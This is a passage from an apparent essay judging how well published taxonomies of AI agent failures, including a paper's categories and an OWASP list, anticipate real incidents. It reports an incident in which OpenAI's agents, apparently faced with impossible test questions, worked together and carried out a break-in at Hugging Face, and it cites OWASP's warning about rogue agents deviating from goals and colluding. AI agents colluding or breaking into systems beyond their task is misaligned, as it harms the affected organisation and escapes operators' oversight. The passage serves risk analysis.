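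*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* bases its categories for failures between people and agents on 695 incidents. To test the categories, the researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over. They found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing categories. This is good evidence that the categories cover the kinds of incident already in the databases they searched. It's weaker evidence about future incidents, because the 23 came from the same databases.

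The Hugging Face incident is a better test of foresight because it happened after OWASP, Microsoft and Chu had published the categories in the table. OWASP came closest to anticipating it. In January 2026, six months before the break-in, Sotiropoulos wrote that rogue agents might deviate from their goals and collude. But he described them as "compromised or malicious", and nobody had compromised OpenAI's agents. Someone using the list would have had a reason to watch for agents working together, but no warning that impossible test questions could lead them to do so.
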